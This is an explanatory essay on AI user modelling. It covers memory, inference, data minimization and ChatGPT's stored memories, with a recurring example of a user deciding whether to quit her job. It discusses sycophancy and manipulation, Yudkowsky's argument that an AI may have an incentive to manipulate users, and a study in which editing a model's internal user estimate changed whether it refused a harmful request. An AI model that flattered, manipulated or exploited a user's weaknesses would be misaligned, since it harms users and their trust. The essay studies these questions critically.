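# How Much Should an AI Model Its User? Responsiveness, Privacy and Manipulation

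## What does it mean for an AI to model its user?

A user model is whatever information an AI system holds about a particular user that can change its output. The idea dates back to at least 1979, when the computer scientist Elaine Rich proposed sorting people into stereotypes. Her research produced Grundy, a librarian program that inferred what kind of reader someone was, suggested novels to fit, and revised its stereotypes as readers reacted. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces the field from Grundy through online shops that tailored offers to a customer's clicks to recommender systems that run on neural networks. Early systems asked people about themselves, but many people found the forms tedious or did not want to answer, so later systems came to rely on observing behaviour.

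AI assistants, the chatbots that companies build on large language models, hold both stated information, which the user gave about herself, and inferred information, which the system concluded from other evidence, such as her vocabulary or the places she mentions. Purificato and colleagues define a user model as a structured representation and treat "user profile" as a synonym. This definition is too narrow for a language model, because a stray remark from ten messages ago can alter the reply without being part of any structured representation. A profile is better understood as one part of the user model. It is a summary of the user, written by the user or by the system, that the language model receives as context. Personalization means changing the system's output for a user based on information about that user.

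### One question and three facts

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she should quit her job. She mentions that she has debts, has recently been depressed, and would really like some reassurance.

Knowing about her debts changes the assistant's advice most clearly. The assistant can then ask how many months of repayments her savings would cover and whether she could find the next job first, instead of only discussing job satisfaction and notice periods. A lender could use the same fact to sell her an expensive loan, and a shop could use it to guess what she will pay.

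Her depression matters because low mood can make a tolerable job look hopeless, and because a bad job can cause low mood. An assistant that knows about it can mention sick leave or suggest that she discuss the decision with her doctor. But it could also treat everything she asks later as a symptom. The information would be valuable to an advertiser, an insurer, or anyone who wanted to influence her when she was less able to resist.

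The wish for reassurance may be more useful for steering her than the other two, even though it looks the most harmless, because it describes what she wants to hear. Privacy laws are unlikely to list it as sensitive data. Knowing it also helps the assistant choose a tone, and perhaps begin with what is sound in her thinking before it discusses the repayments.

### Knowing people and knowing a person

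Without the three facts, the assistant would still know a great deal about people who want to quit their jobs. This general knowledge of how people think, judge and behave is a human model, a term from AI safety research. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant use it for an AI's models of human preferences, of how people judge outcomes, and of human thought and behaviour more generally.

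An AI's model of its user is separate from its model of people in general. At the start of a first conversation, a chatbot has a detailed human model but little or no user model. A thermostat that has learned when its owner comes home has a small user model and no human model. An assistant uses both together, since the fact that a user was recently depressed is useful only to a system that already connects depression with sleep, work and judgement. But limiting one model does not limit the other. If a user deletes every stored fact about herself, the assistant keeps all its general knowledge of human psychology.

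Most of what a language model knows about human psychology comes from training on text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adds knowledge of what people like in an answer. People choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a paper on training assistants to remember their users, points out that this procedure mainly captures the preferences of a population rather than those of an individual.

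*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) argues that RLHF encourages models to form representations of their users, because an answer that suits the person judging it earns a higher score. A model that works out whom it is talking to can earn that score honestly, by giving a better answer, or dishonestly, by taking advantage of what that person will fail to notice.

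### Where a user model sits

The most obvious place is the conversation itself. A language model continues a text, called its context, and anything in the context can affect what comes next. Prompting personalizes a model by putting facts about the user in the context. She may type them herself or save standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) explains that developers also attach earlier messages, or summaries of them, to each new message behind the scenes, which is why the assistant still "remembers" the debts five questions later. When she opens a new chat, that information no longer reaches the model, though the company may keep the log for training or debugging.

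Memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next. It is usually stored outside the language model, whose parameters do not change. Software saves old chats, summaries or single facts, searches for those that seem relevant, and adds them to the context of the new conversation. The result depends heavily on this search, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A poor search may miss the user's debts, for example, and retrieve her taste in films.

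*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial systems with memory of this kind. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT's memory that uses a background process, which the company calls "dreaming", to compile memories from past conversations without users explicitly asking it to. Users can read a summary of these memories, correct it, and give instructions about topics.

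A user model can also be stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. Developers do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on selected examples so that the model learns to imitate them. The examples could be one user's messages, but Sampson and Bogen report that companies mostly fine-tune for a profession or an organisation. Fine-tuning for each user requires a lot of data from people who have supplied little, risks teaching the model their accidental habits, and takes far more computing than looking up stored information. Deleting a fact from weights is also much harder than deleting it from a database.

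A model can also represent its user in its internal states, which requires neither memory nor fine-tuning. As it reads a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and these can encode a guess about who is writing. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, and the model answers in euros. Had she mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, it would have assumed Japan. Something in the model represents a nationality even though the user never stated one.

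Researchers usually look for a user model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute of the user from the AI's activations. But the wording of a conversation may already reveal that attribute. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the results of four influential probing studies, one of them on users' demographics, with what could be predicted from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. A probe's high accuracy is therefore not enough by itself to establish that an AI has formed a user model, though it doesn't rule one out.

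Interventions are better evidence because they show how changing the internal state affects the model's answers. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed a model's activations into 128 numbers. They trained this summary so that a second copy of the model, which saw the summary but not the conversation, would give the same answers about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, pushing the summary towards a different attribute (from male to female, say) flipped 78% of the model's answers about that attribute, while a push of the same size in a random direction flipped 13%.

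The edits were imprecise, as 37% of answers about other attributes also changed. But they affected more than answers to questions about the user. When Holmov and colleagues edited the model's estimate of the user's intentions, they changed whether it refused an identically worded harmful request. They were reading and editing the model's guess about the user, which may be wrong but still affects the answer as much as a correct guess would.

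A user who switches memory off clears only one of several places where an assistant can hold information about her. The assistant still has the current conversation and whatever the network infers about her while processing it.

### Where a limit can apply

A system can collect information about its user, infer more from it, store it, and use it in an answer. A limit can apply to any of these steps.

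A limit on collection might stop an assistant from asking a user about money or reading her bank's emails, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from inferring things she hasn't told it. If she says that she sleeps badly, has stopped seeing friends and has just started a new prescription, it can infer that she is depressed even if she never mentions depression. A limit on storage would let it use that conclusion tonight but not keep it until tomorrow. A limit on use would let it keep the conclusion but use it only for questions about her health and her job.

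Sampson and Bogen describe a case very close to hers, in which someone tells a chatbot about a health condition to get answers about symptoms and treatment, but does not want this information to shape advertising or replies on unrelated subjects. They doubt that users can manage such limits alone across dozens of services, and they point to a technical difficulty. An engineer can lock the diagnosis column in a database, but a conversation isn't divided into columns, so the developer must first build something that recognises a diagnosis in the text.

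The question "How much should it know?" covers how much information the system holds, how sensitive that information is, how long the system keeps it, and what it may use it for. These vary separately. An assistant could hold two thousand facts about a user's cooking for ten years without troubling anyone, but a single fact about her depression, held for an hour, could do her serious harm if it reached her employer in that time.

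Like duration, the amount of information can be put in numbers. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ at the start and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty left once $Y$ is known. The unit is the bit, or the nat for those who prefer natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Let $X$ have two outcomes: the user is in debt, or she is not. If half the people who ask about quitting are in debt, the assistant starts with the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, which is one bit. If she tells it the truth, the uncertainty falls to zero, and her statement carried one bit. Now suppose she says nothing and the assistant has only a hint, one that points to the right answer three times in four, whichever answer that is. The remaining uncertainty is

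$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits,}$$

so the hint carried about 0.19 bits. A hint that is right half the time carries none.

A limit in bits is attractive because one can prove that a system meets it, much as one can prove with differential privacy that an output depends only slightly on any one person's data. But a count of bits doesn't measure how sensitive the information is. If one asker in twenty has recently been depressed, a truthful yes or no on that point carries only 0.29 bits on average, less than a third as much as the answer about debt, because the answer is nearly always no. This average obscures the fact that someone who answers yes reveals 4.3 bits.

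### Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose the assistant tells the user that quitting is brave and that she will be fine. If it says this because she wants to hear it, even though her debts make quitting too risky, it is being sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or mirroring a user when the situation calls for correction or independence.

Persuasion is a wider term that means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. An assistant that convinces her to wait for another offer by comparing her repayments with her savings has persuaded her and helped her. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving someone or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. If the assistant gets her to wait by hinting, without evidence, that she will fall ill again as soon as she resigns, it has manipulated her, even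 if waiting was the right decision. Sycophancy may not change anyone's mind, for example if she has already written the resignation letter, and manipulation may well involve telling her something she very much doesn't want to hear.

Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalization is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. A user who mentioned her depression would presumably endorse a gentler tone, but object if the system used her depression to keep her chatting. The rule works less well for sycophancy, because a user who wants reassurance may endorse getting it even when fully informed.

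An AI does not strictly need a user model to manipulate people. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), in *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, separates systems that adapt to a user from systems that merely seem human, and warns that a humorous or friendly manner can lead to manipulation and over-reliance even without memory or personal data. The motive to manipulate need not come from a user model either. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that a sufficiently general AI with any goal that depends on its users will by default have a reason to influence them, if only to get easier instructions. His argument is about incentives in future systems, not observed behavior in current ones. In both cases, a user model would help the system tailor its influence to a particular person. A general model of humans can include the fact that frightened people are easier to influence, but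 the system needs a user model to represent that a particular woman is frightened, and of what.

An AI needs information about its user to help her well. Advice on quitting her job, for example, could ruin her if it ignores her debts. But knowing less about her protects her privacy, because the system can expose or pass on any fact it holds. It also protects her from manipulation, because the system can't target a weakness it doesn't know about. These aims conflict because the facts that would make the advice good are largely the ones that show where she is weak.

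## How much does knowing the user improve help, and how little is enough?

If an assistant could advise the user just as well without knowing about her debts, it would have no reason to hold that fact, and helping her would no longer conflict with protecting her. So it matters how much such facts improve the help. In theory, some kinds of help require information about the user, but in experiments the gain has often been small, and extra information has sometimes made answers worse.

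### A goal that only the user knows

The formal case for user modelling is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a human and a robot who act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ is what the human wants, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and revises these probabilities as it watches her. It can't maximize their shared reward without learning what she values, so she has a reason to teach it.

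Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, has a machine infer a person's goal by watching her, assuming she acts as she would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this assumption wastes information. In one of their examples, the human can make two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

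A human with $\theta = 0.49$ prefers staples very slightly. If she acts as if alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot learns only that $\theta$ is below one half, so its average estimate is 0.25 and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes herself but gains 4.1 on the robot's. A user does something similar when she tells an assistant that she is torn about leaving her job, instead of just asking it to draft a resignation letter.

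Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the two players can act optimally using only the current state of the world and the robot's belief about $\theta$. The robot can therefore discard the history behind that belief. This suggests that an assistant could keep a good estimate of what the user wants instead of years of transcripts, although the estimate may be just as sensitive.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the human's best move also depends on what the robot already believes, and what the robot should learn from her move depends on her whole strategy. If a user always mentions her debts when she has any, an assistant can infer from her silence that she has none.

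In the game, the assistant has exactly the same reward as the user. Nothing guarantees this for a real product, and an assistant with a different reward could use the same knowledge of $\theta$ against her.

### Eight plans and three bits

The assistance game explains why an assistant should learn about its user. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, give a limit on how far it can adapt to her without doing so. Let $S$ be the user's state, meaning her goals, constraints and commitments. Let $H$ be the history, everything the system has received about her, including her requests, and let $A$ be its action. Then

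$$I(S;A) \le I(S;H).$$

The proof takes two lines. The system computes $A$ from $H$, so for anyone who already has $H$, the action adds no information about $S$, and $I(S;A \mid H) = 0$. The information that $H$ and $A$ carry together about $S$ can be split in two ways:

$$I(S;H) + I(S;A \mid H) = I(S;A) + I(S;H \mid A).$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, which gives the bound. A better model may use the history better, but it can't tailor its action to facts about this user that the history doesn't reveal, however much it knows about people in general.

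Suppose the user has decided to leave her job but still has to choose whether to stay in her field, whether to work full time, and whether to move to another city. If the eight possible plans are equally likely, the assistant's uncertainty about which one she wants is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. An assistant that always recommends the right plan has $I(S;A) = 3$ bits, so its history must contain at least three bits of information about her.

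Three yes/no questions, one for each choice, supply exactly that, because each truthful answer halves the number of plans left. "Do you want plan five?" supplies only 0.54 bits, because the answer is usually no. An assistant that asked about the plans one at a time would need 4.4 questions on average.

The assistant could also try to infer her choices from hints. If it has one hint for each choice, and each hint is right 75% of the time, it finds the right plan 42% of the time. If it has three independent hints for each choice, nine in all, and follows the majority, it finds the right plan 60% of the time. More hints would raise that rate further, but never to 100%.

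The nine hints are also likely to expose more of her life than the answers would. They might come from her searches, her messages to her sister and her bank statements, each of which reveals much besides the three choices. The answers reveal three bits, and she knows she has given them. But inference takes no effort on her part, and it can work when she doesn't know what she wants or would rather not answer.

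An assistant can combine the two by using what it has inferred to decide what to ask. If it is already 95% sure that she wants to stay in her field, it would learn little by asking about that, and it should usually ask about moving first. It should still check the likely answer if acting on a wrong guess would cause serious problems, for example before it sends out applications.

Real preferences are rarely spread so evenly. If half of all such users want the same plan and the rest are divided equally among the other seven, the uncertainty falls to 2.4 bits. An assistant that recommends the popular plan to everyone is then right half the time, even though its recommendation carries no information about any of them. So the bound limits how much an assistant can tailor its answers, but an untailored answer can still be good. Talebirad and colleagues acknowledge that a system can also tailor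 its answer to facts about a user without helping her. They say that testing whether missing information limits a system requires comparing the same system with and without that information.

### What personalization adds in practice

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a comparison of this kind with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

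- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model after fine-tuning on everyone's ratings pooled together;
- a version that also learned a separate code for each person from that person's own ratings;
- a model whose prompt described the user, through either demographic facts or a summary that GPT-4o had written.

Participants chose the individually tuned model's first answer in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model's in 28.5%, the standard model's in 22.0% and the prompted model's in 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points above the standard one on a 100-point scale and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like. Companies commonly personalize their products by adding descriptions to the prompt, but the prompted model scored 3.6 points below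 the standard one.

Answer length explains part of that poor result, because the prompted models wrote shorter answers and people tended to choose longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose the prompted model, while the individually tuned model kept its lead over the standard one. The ratings also measure what people liked, and participants rewarded the models for the added sycophancy that came from fine-tuning.

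*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that people did not rate a personalized chatbot as more useful, competent or appropriate than a control group rated one without personalization. The study had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered nothing between sessions for the control group, received summaries of earlier sessions for a second group, and received a summary of a long survey for a third. People in the two personalized groups did notice that the chatbot knew about them. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the five days in every group.

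After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The memory group's chatbot had only instructions to personalize and no stored information yet, so memory can't have caused the difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the instructions may have. The design may also have limited how much stored information could help, because the researchers set the topics and each session lasted 15 to 20 minutes, long enough for people to explain the problem to a chatbot that had no stored information about them.

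Personalization has done better on tasks that depend on someone's habits. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark with tasks such as tagging films as a particular person would or writing headlines in that person's style. Showing the model some of the person's past work raised the log probability it assigned to their real output by 0.041 per token (a word or part of a word). Showing it similar records from other people instead raised it by 0.024. Strangers' data thus provided more than half of the apparent benefit of knowing the person, presumably because any good example shows the model what the task requires.

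Data about many people can also show an assistant what it needs to find out about a user. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unprompted, concludes that such data can identify what people's preferences differ on, such as timing and how much the assistant should do by itself, but can't fully determine what a given user prefers. In the example of the eight plans, an assistant could learn which three questions to ask from data about other people, but it would still need the user's answers.

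### When the safe answer depends on the user

Knowing the user can help little on average but help a few people a lot. A calorie target that suits most adults could harm someone recovering from an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. They had another model rate the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular person from a set of profiles that health and finance professionals wrote.

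The same answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user, 5 to 6 for people with few vulnerabilities, and 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people, who had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The exact numbers depend on the judging model, which Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate against human experts, but the drop appeared for all three models and in both subjects.

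They then added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. This did not completely close the gap, whether the facts were those users said they would be likely to mention or those professionals ranked as most relevant. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) reports that models did not reliably adjust to what was unsafe for a particular user, on a benchmark that assumes they already know the user's profile. Prompting them to reason step by step helped. An assistant must therefore recognise what a fact about the user implies for its answer, as well as know the fact.

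Sometimes an assistant has to infer the vulnerability. Age prediction estimates whether a user is a minor from how they write and what they ask about, so that stricter rules can apply. Distress detection looks for signs that someone may be in crisis. Asking the user is less reliable here than it was for the eight plans, because a child who wants unrestricted access can lie and a person in crisis may hide it.

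Systems that infer a user's age or detect a crisis can miss real cases and raise false alarms. At the same error rates, a rarer condition produces more false alarms for each real case found. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 10,000 users are minors, and its age predictor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It misses 100 minors and flags 450 adults, who make up a third of everyone flagged. Now suppose 100 in 100,000 conversations come from people in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 90 of these conversations and raises 999 false alarms, about eleven for each real case it finds.

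Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on what the system does next. A false alarm does little harm if the system asks a gentle question or gives the number of a crisis line, but it can do real harm if the system alerts a relative or locks an adult's account. An adult may also have to upload an identity document to correct a wrong age, so the system ends up collecting more data about users in order to protect them. Distress detection can at least work within the current conversation, without storing anything.

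### When more information makes answers worse

A user who asks how to descale a kettle doesn't need a reply that mentions her depression. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake over-personalization and measures three forms of it: bringing in irrelevant memories, repeating the same memories, and deferring to the user. Its 1,700 test items were built from the long chat histories of 20 people. The study tested six language models, each without memory and with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the scores by 26% to 61%.

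Part of this test is easy for a model without memory, since it can't bring up facts it doesn't have. But the more elaborate memory systems generally did worse than the simplest one, which just searches old chats. With GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 83 without memory to 56 with simple search and to 42 with a system called MEMOS. Although MEMOS was worse than simple search at leaving memories out of its answers, it was better at recalling them, answering 78% of the questions correctly on a separate test of recall, against 49% for simple search.

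Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two stages. The memory systems returned entries even when nothing stored was relevant to the question. The models then gave these entries more than twice as much attention as the question itself, after adjusting for length. Filtering and compressing the memories helped only partly and often made useful personalization worse.

Information about the user can also distort an answer without appearing in it. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on their understanding of other people's emotions. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model must say what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy, whoever is asking. Fang and colleagues removed any question whose answer annotators thought might reasonably vary with a person's background. They then added a profile of the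 user to the prompt, describing someone who was either wealthy and well connected or had few resources.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Adding any profile lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about eleven points, and a disadvantaged profile lowered it by about three more. Several other strong models also did worse for disadvantaged users, but Qwen2.5 7B did better for them, and GPT-OSS 20B improved with either profile. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may differ in size in newer ones. Fang and colleagues also trained two small models to disregard irrelevant profiles. In one of them, a 5.5-point gap in favour of advantaged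 users became a 2.3-point gap in favour of disadvantaged users, and the model became somewhat worse at following instructions.

An assistant can also make mistakes by using group membership to guess what someone wants, because it usually provides little information about individual preferences. If knowing someone's group raises the chance of guessing an either-or preference correctly from 50% to 60%, the assistant gains only 0.03 bits of information. It will still be wrong about four people in ten, and they may feel stereotyped.

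For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 800 Americans put the same questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts in spring 2025 and send back the answers. They found little personalization by race or gender overall, though men and women received clearly different haircut suggestions. Some guesses were badly wrong. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60 people, of whom only two identified as queer men.

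Withholding such guesses can also make help less relevant for people outside a majority, because that majority's tastes can become the default. When people asked ChatGPT about cuisines, 378 of 387 usable answers included both Italian and Mexican. In a separate survey of 1,200 people, Wang and colleagues found that Black people and women wanted more personalization based on demographics than White people and men did, but also worried more about stereotyped answers. An assistant could avoid both generic and stereotyped suggestions by asking what someone likes to eat.

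### Searching for the least that is enough

Data minimization means collecting, keeping or using only the personal data that a purpose needs. Applying it requires working out which data that is, and several groups have treated this as a search problem.

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, start from a single message. Suppose a nurse writes that she works at a named hospital in Leeds, owes £14,000 and wants to know whether to resign. The software marks each sensitive detail and can keep it, make it vaguer ("a city in England") or delete it. The search then runs as follows:

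1. It tests each detail separately. If the answer gets worse both when the detail is deleted and when it is made vaguer, the detail stays.
2. It gives every other detail the strongest protection that passed the first test and checks whether the answer is still good enough.
3. If the answer fails, it restores a little information at a time, trying the more private versions first.
4. It stops at the first version that passes.

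On everyday prompts rich in personal details, GPT-5 needed only 5.7% of the details in full. The search could delete 85.7% and make the rest vaguer. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7% in full. A more capable model could thus do the same work with less personal data, so how much is necessary depends on the model. But the details were mostly names, places, dates, employers and the like, which an answer can often do without, and the software put them back into the reply where needed, so the figures don't show that GPT-5 could advise the nurse without knowing about her debt.

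The method also can't protect her as it stands, because it judges each shortened message against the answer to the original, so the model has to see the original. It measures how much people overshare. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict the minimum without the search, the models usually disclosed too much, often making a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

For stored histories, Liu and colleagues built a method called ENOUGH, which assembles a new profile for each request. A search tool first finds up to 20 past records that might be relevant. A small controller starts with an empty profile and, at each step, either adds one record or stops. Its aim is to maximize

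$$J = U - \lambda c,$$

where $U$ is the usefulness of the profile, $c$ is its length in tokens and $\lambda$ sets the price of length. Usefulness includes a bonus for records that help more than similar records from other people. The controller learns from many trial profiles to estimate what each addition will eventually be worth, since two records may be useful only together. It stops when no addition looks better than stopping, which may be before it has added anything.

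ENOUGH beat eight other methods on all six tasks, with two different language models. Its profiles averaged 510 tokens, against 905 for the strongest competitor. Liu and colleagues also tested profiles of fixed length and got the best quality with five records. With ten, quality dropped slightly, and the profile did worse than no profile in 32% of cases, up from 23% with five. When they forced the controller to add three more records after it had stopped, the additions helped in 10% of cases and hurt in 36%. But ENOUGH minimizes length, and a short profile can still include sensitive facts, such as a hospital stay for depression.

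Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2025), in *Structured Personalization*, offer a mathematical guarantee for a simpler method. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds whichever fact improves the answer most, within limits such as "at most three facts about hobbies". They assume that extra facts never hurt and that returns diminish. If $X$ is a smaller set of facts contained in a larger set $Y$, then a new fact $e$ must add at least as much to $X$ as to $Y$:

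$$U(X \cup \{e\}) - U(X) \ge U(Y \cup \{e\}) - U(Y).$$

Under these assumptions, the greedy choice is always at least half as useful as the best possible one. In 5,000 small random problems, it was on average 99.6% as useful as the best choice, and never less than 91%.

These problems were synthetic, and real user data can break both assumptions. OP-Bench and ENOUGH show that extra facts sometimes hurt. Returns can also increase, as they do with the eight plans. The assistant picks the right plan one time in eight with no answers, one time in four with one answer, half the time with two, and every time with three, so the last answer helps the most. Some facts also make sense only together with others, so choosing one brings in the others, and Platnick and colleagues don't count these added facts toward the limits. If a consultant forbids any mention of clients, a project's description could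 still bring in the client's name.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or songs from what someone has already chosen, offer the largest test. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, look for the smallest part $K$ of each user's history $H$ that keeps a set share $\eta$ of the original quality $Q$:

$$\min |K| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{Q(K)}{Q(H)} \ge \eta.$$

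Leysen and colleagues' algorithm starts with the full history and tries removing each item in turn. It deletes the one whose removal leaves the best recommendations, and repeats this until any further deletion would push quality below the limit. With $\eta = 0.98$, which allows a 2% loss of quality, it could discard about half of the Netflix data in one recommender system. When no loss was allowed, the same system needed more than 98% of the data.

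The minimum also varied between people. Users with long histories could usually lose a larger share of their data, but even among people with histories of similar length, some needed far more than others, perhaps because their tastes were harder to predict. A single limit for everyone would give some users poor recommendations and keep unnecessary data about others. But finding each person's minimum takes a lot of computation, about 6,300 runs of the recommender per user for Netflix.

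All these methods need the larger dataset before they can choose the smaller one. They can reduce what reaches the language model or what a company keeps afterwards, but they don't stop the company from collecting the data. To collect less, an assistant would have to judge in advance what it needs, as it does when it chooses three good questions.

### Help that does not guess goals

An assistant could instead avoid working out what its user wants and try to give her more options. Researchers call this empowerment. It measures how much influence a person's actions have over what happens next:

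$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A_{\text{user}}; S_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $A_{\text{user}}$ is the user's action, $S_{\text{next}}$ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes. A user who can carry out any of the eight plans has three bits of empowerment. An assistant can preserve or increase this number without knowing which plan she prefers, for example by finding a course that would qualify her for a second field. The mistakes of an assistant that does this may also be milder than those of one that confidently pursues the wrong goal.

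But the measure treats all options alike, so eight miserable jobs count as much as eight good ones. To weight them by how much she would like them, the assistant would again need to know her goals. The measure also tends to favour delay. If resigning now would rule out four of her eight plans, her empowerment would fall from three bits to two, and the assistant would discourage her from resigning even if the plan she wants is among the four that remain. Some people want fewer options, like a gambler who asks betting sites to ban him. One person's options can also reduce another's, as when she holds on to three job offers while other applicants wait.

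This approach still requires personal information. The assistant must know which plans she can carry out, even though it doesn't need to know which one she wants. For example, whether she can afford to work part time depends on how much she owes.

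## What does an assistant infer, store and reveal about its user?

Assistants can infer a user's age or state of mind during a conversation and keep details such as how much she owes after it ends, often without her noticing. An assistant that needs that figure to help her doesn't have to do either.

### What ChatGPT remembered

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues used this right to study ChatGPT's memory. Eighty regular users requested their chat histories and donated them. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them. In the conversations that produced these memories, about one user message in eleven led ChatGPT to save something.

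Users had explicitly asked for 4% of the entries, and ChatGPT created the other 96% unasked. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching the messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. Even if they missed as many requests as they found, ChatGPT would still have created 92% of the entries unasked.

OpenAI's rules allow this, because they let ChatGPT save details that might be useful later. Under the same rules, it should not save sensitive information, such as facts about health or religion, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the saved entries against the GDPR's definitions. They found personal data in 28% of the entries, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity, and data that the GDPR specially protects in 7%, most often about health.

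Only 7% of the entries contained specially protected data, but 54% of the 65 users with memories had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about health. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time in a sample of 100 entries, compared with 88% agreement among the humans.

Legal definitions of personal data also leave out some of the information that would be most useful for steering someone. Dash and colleagues quote one entry that describes a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions, and another that records that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. They found psychological information of some kind in 52% of the entries.

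The psychological category is broad, however. Nearly three quarters of its entries contained a desire, which could be an ordinary preference, a hope or a goal, and only 14% contained an emotion. ChatGPT mostly kept lasting facts about people, as OpenAI intended. Such facts stay both useful and sensitive for longer than a passing mood does.

The entries mostly reflected what users had said. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier entries about that user. Shared words are weak evidence of accuracy, though, since "the user wants to quit" shares most of its words with "I don't want to quit". Because matches with earlier entries also count, one mistaken memory can seem to support another.

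Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see, but others were guesses. For example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is reasonable and harmless, but a similar guess could wrongly record that a user has depression when she asked about the symptoms for her sister.

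When Dash and colleagues collected their data, ChatGPT saved entries one at a time during a conversation. OpenAI has since added a background process called "dreaming", so the percentages may be different now.

Dash and colleagues also propose a tool called Attribution Shield, which checks a message before the user sends it. A language model trained to imitate ChatGPT's memory predicts what the message would reveal about her. If this is sensitive, the tool warns her and suggests a wording that doesn't tie the information to her. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" might become a general question about strategies for quitting.

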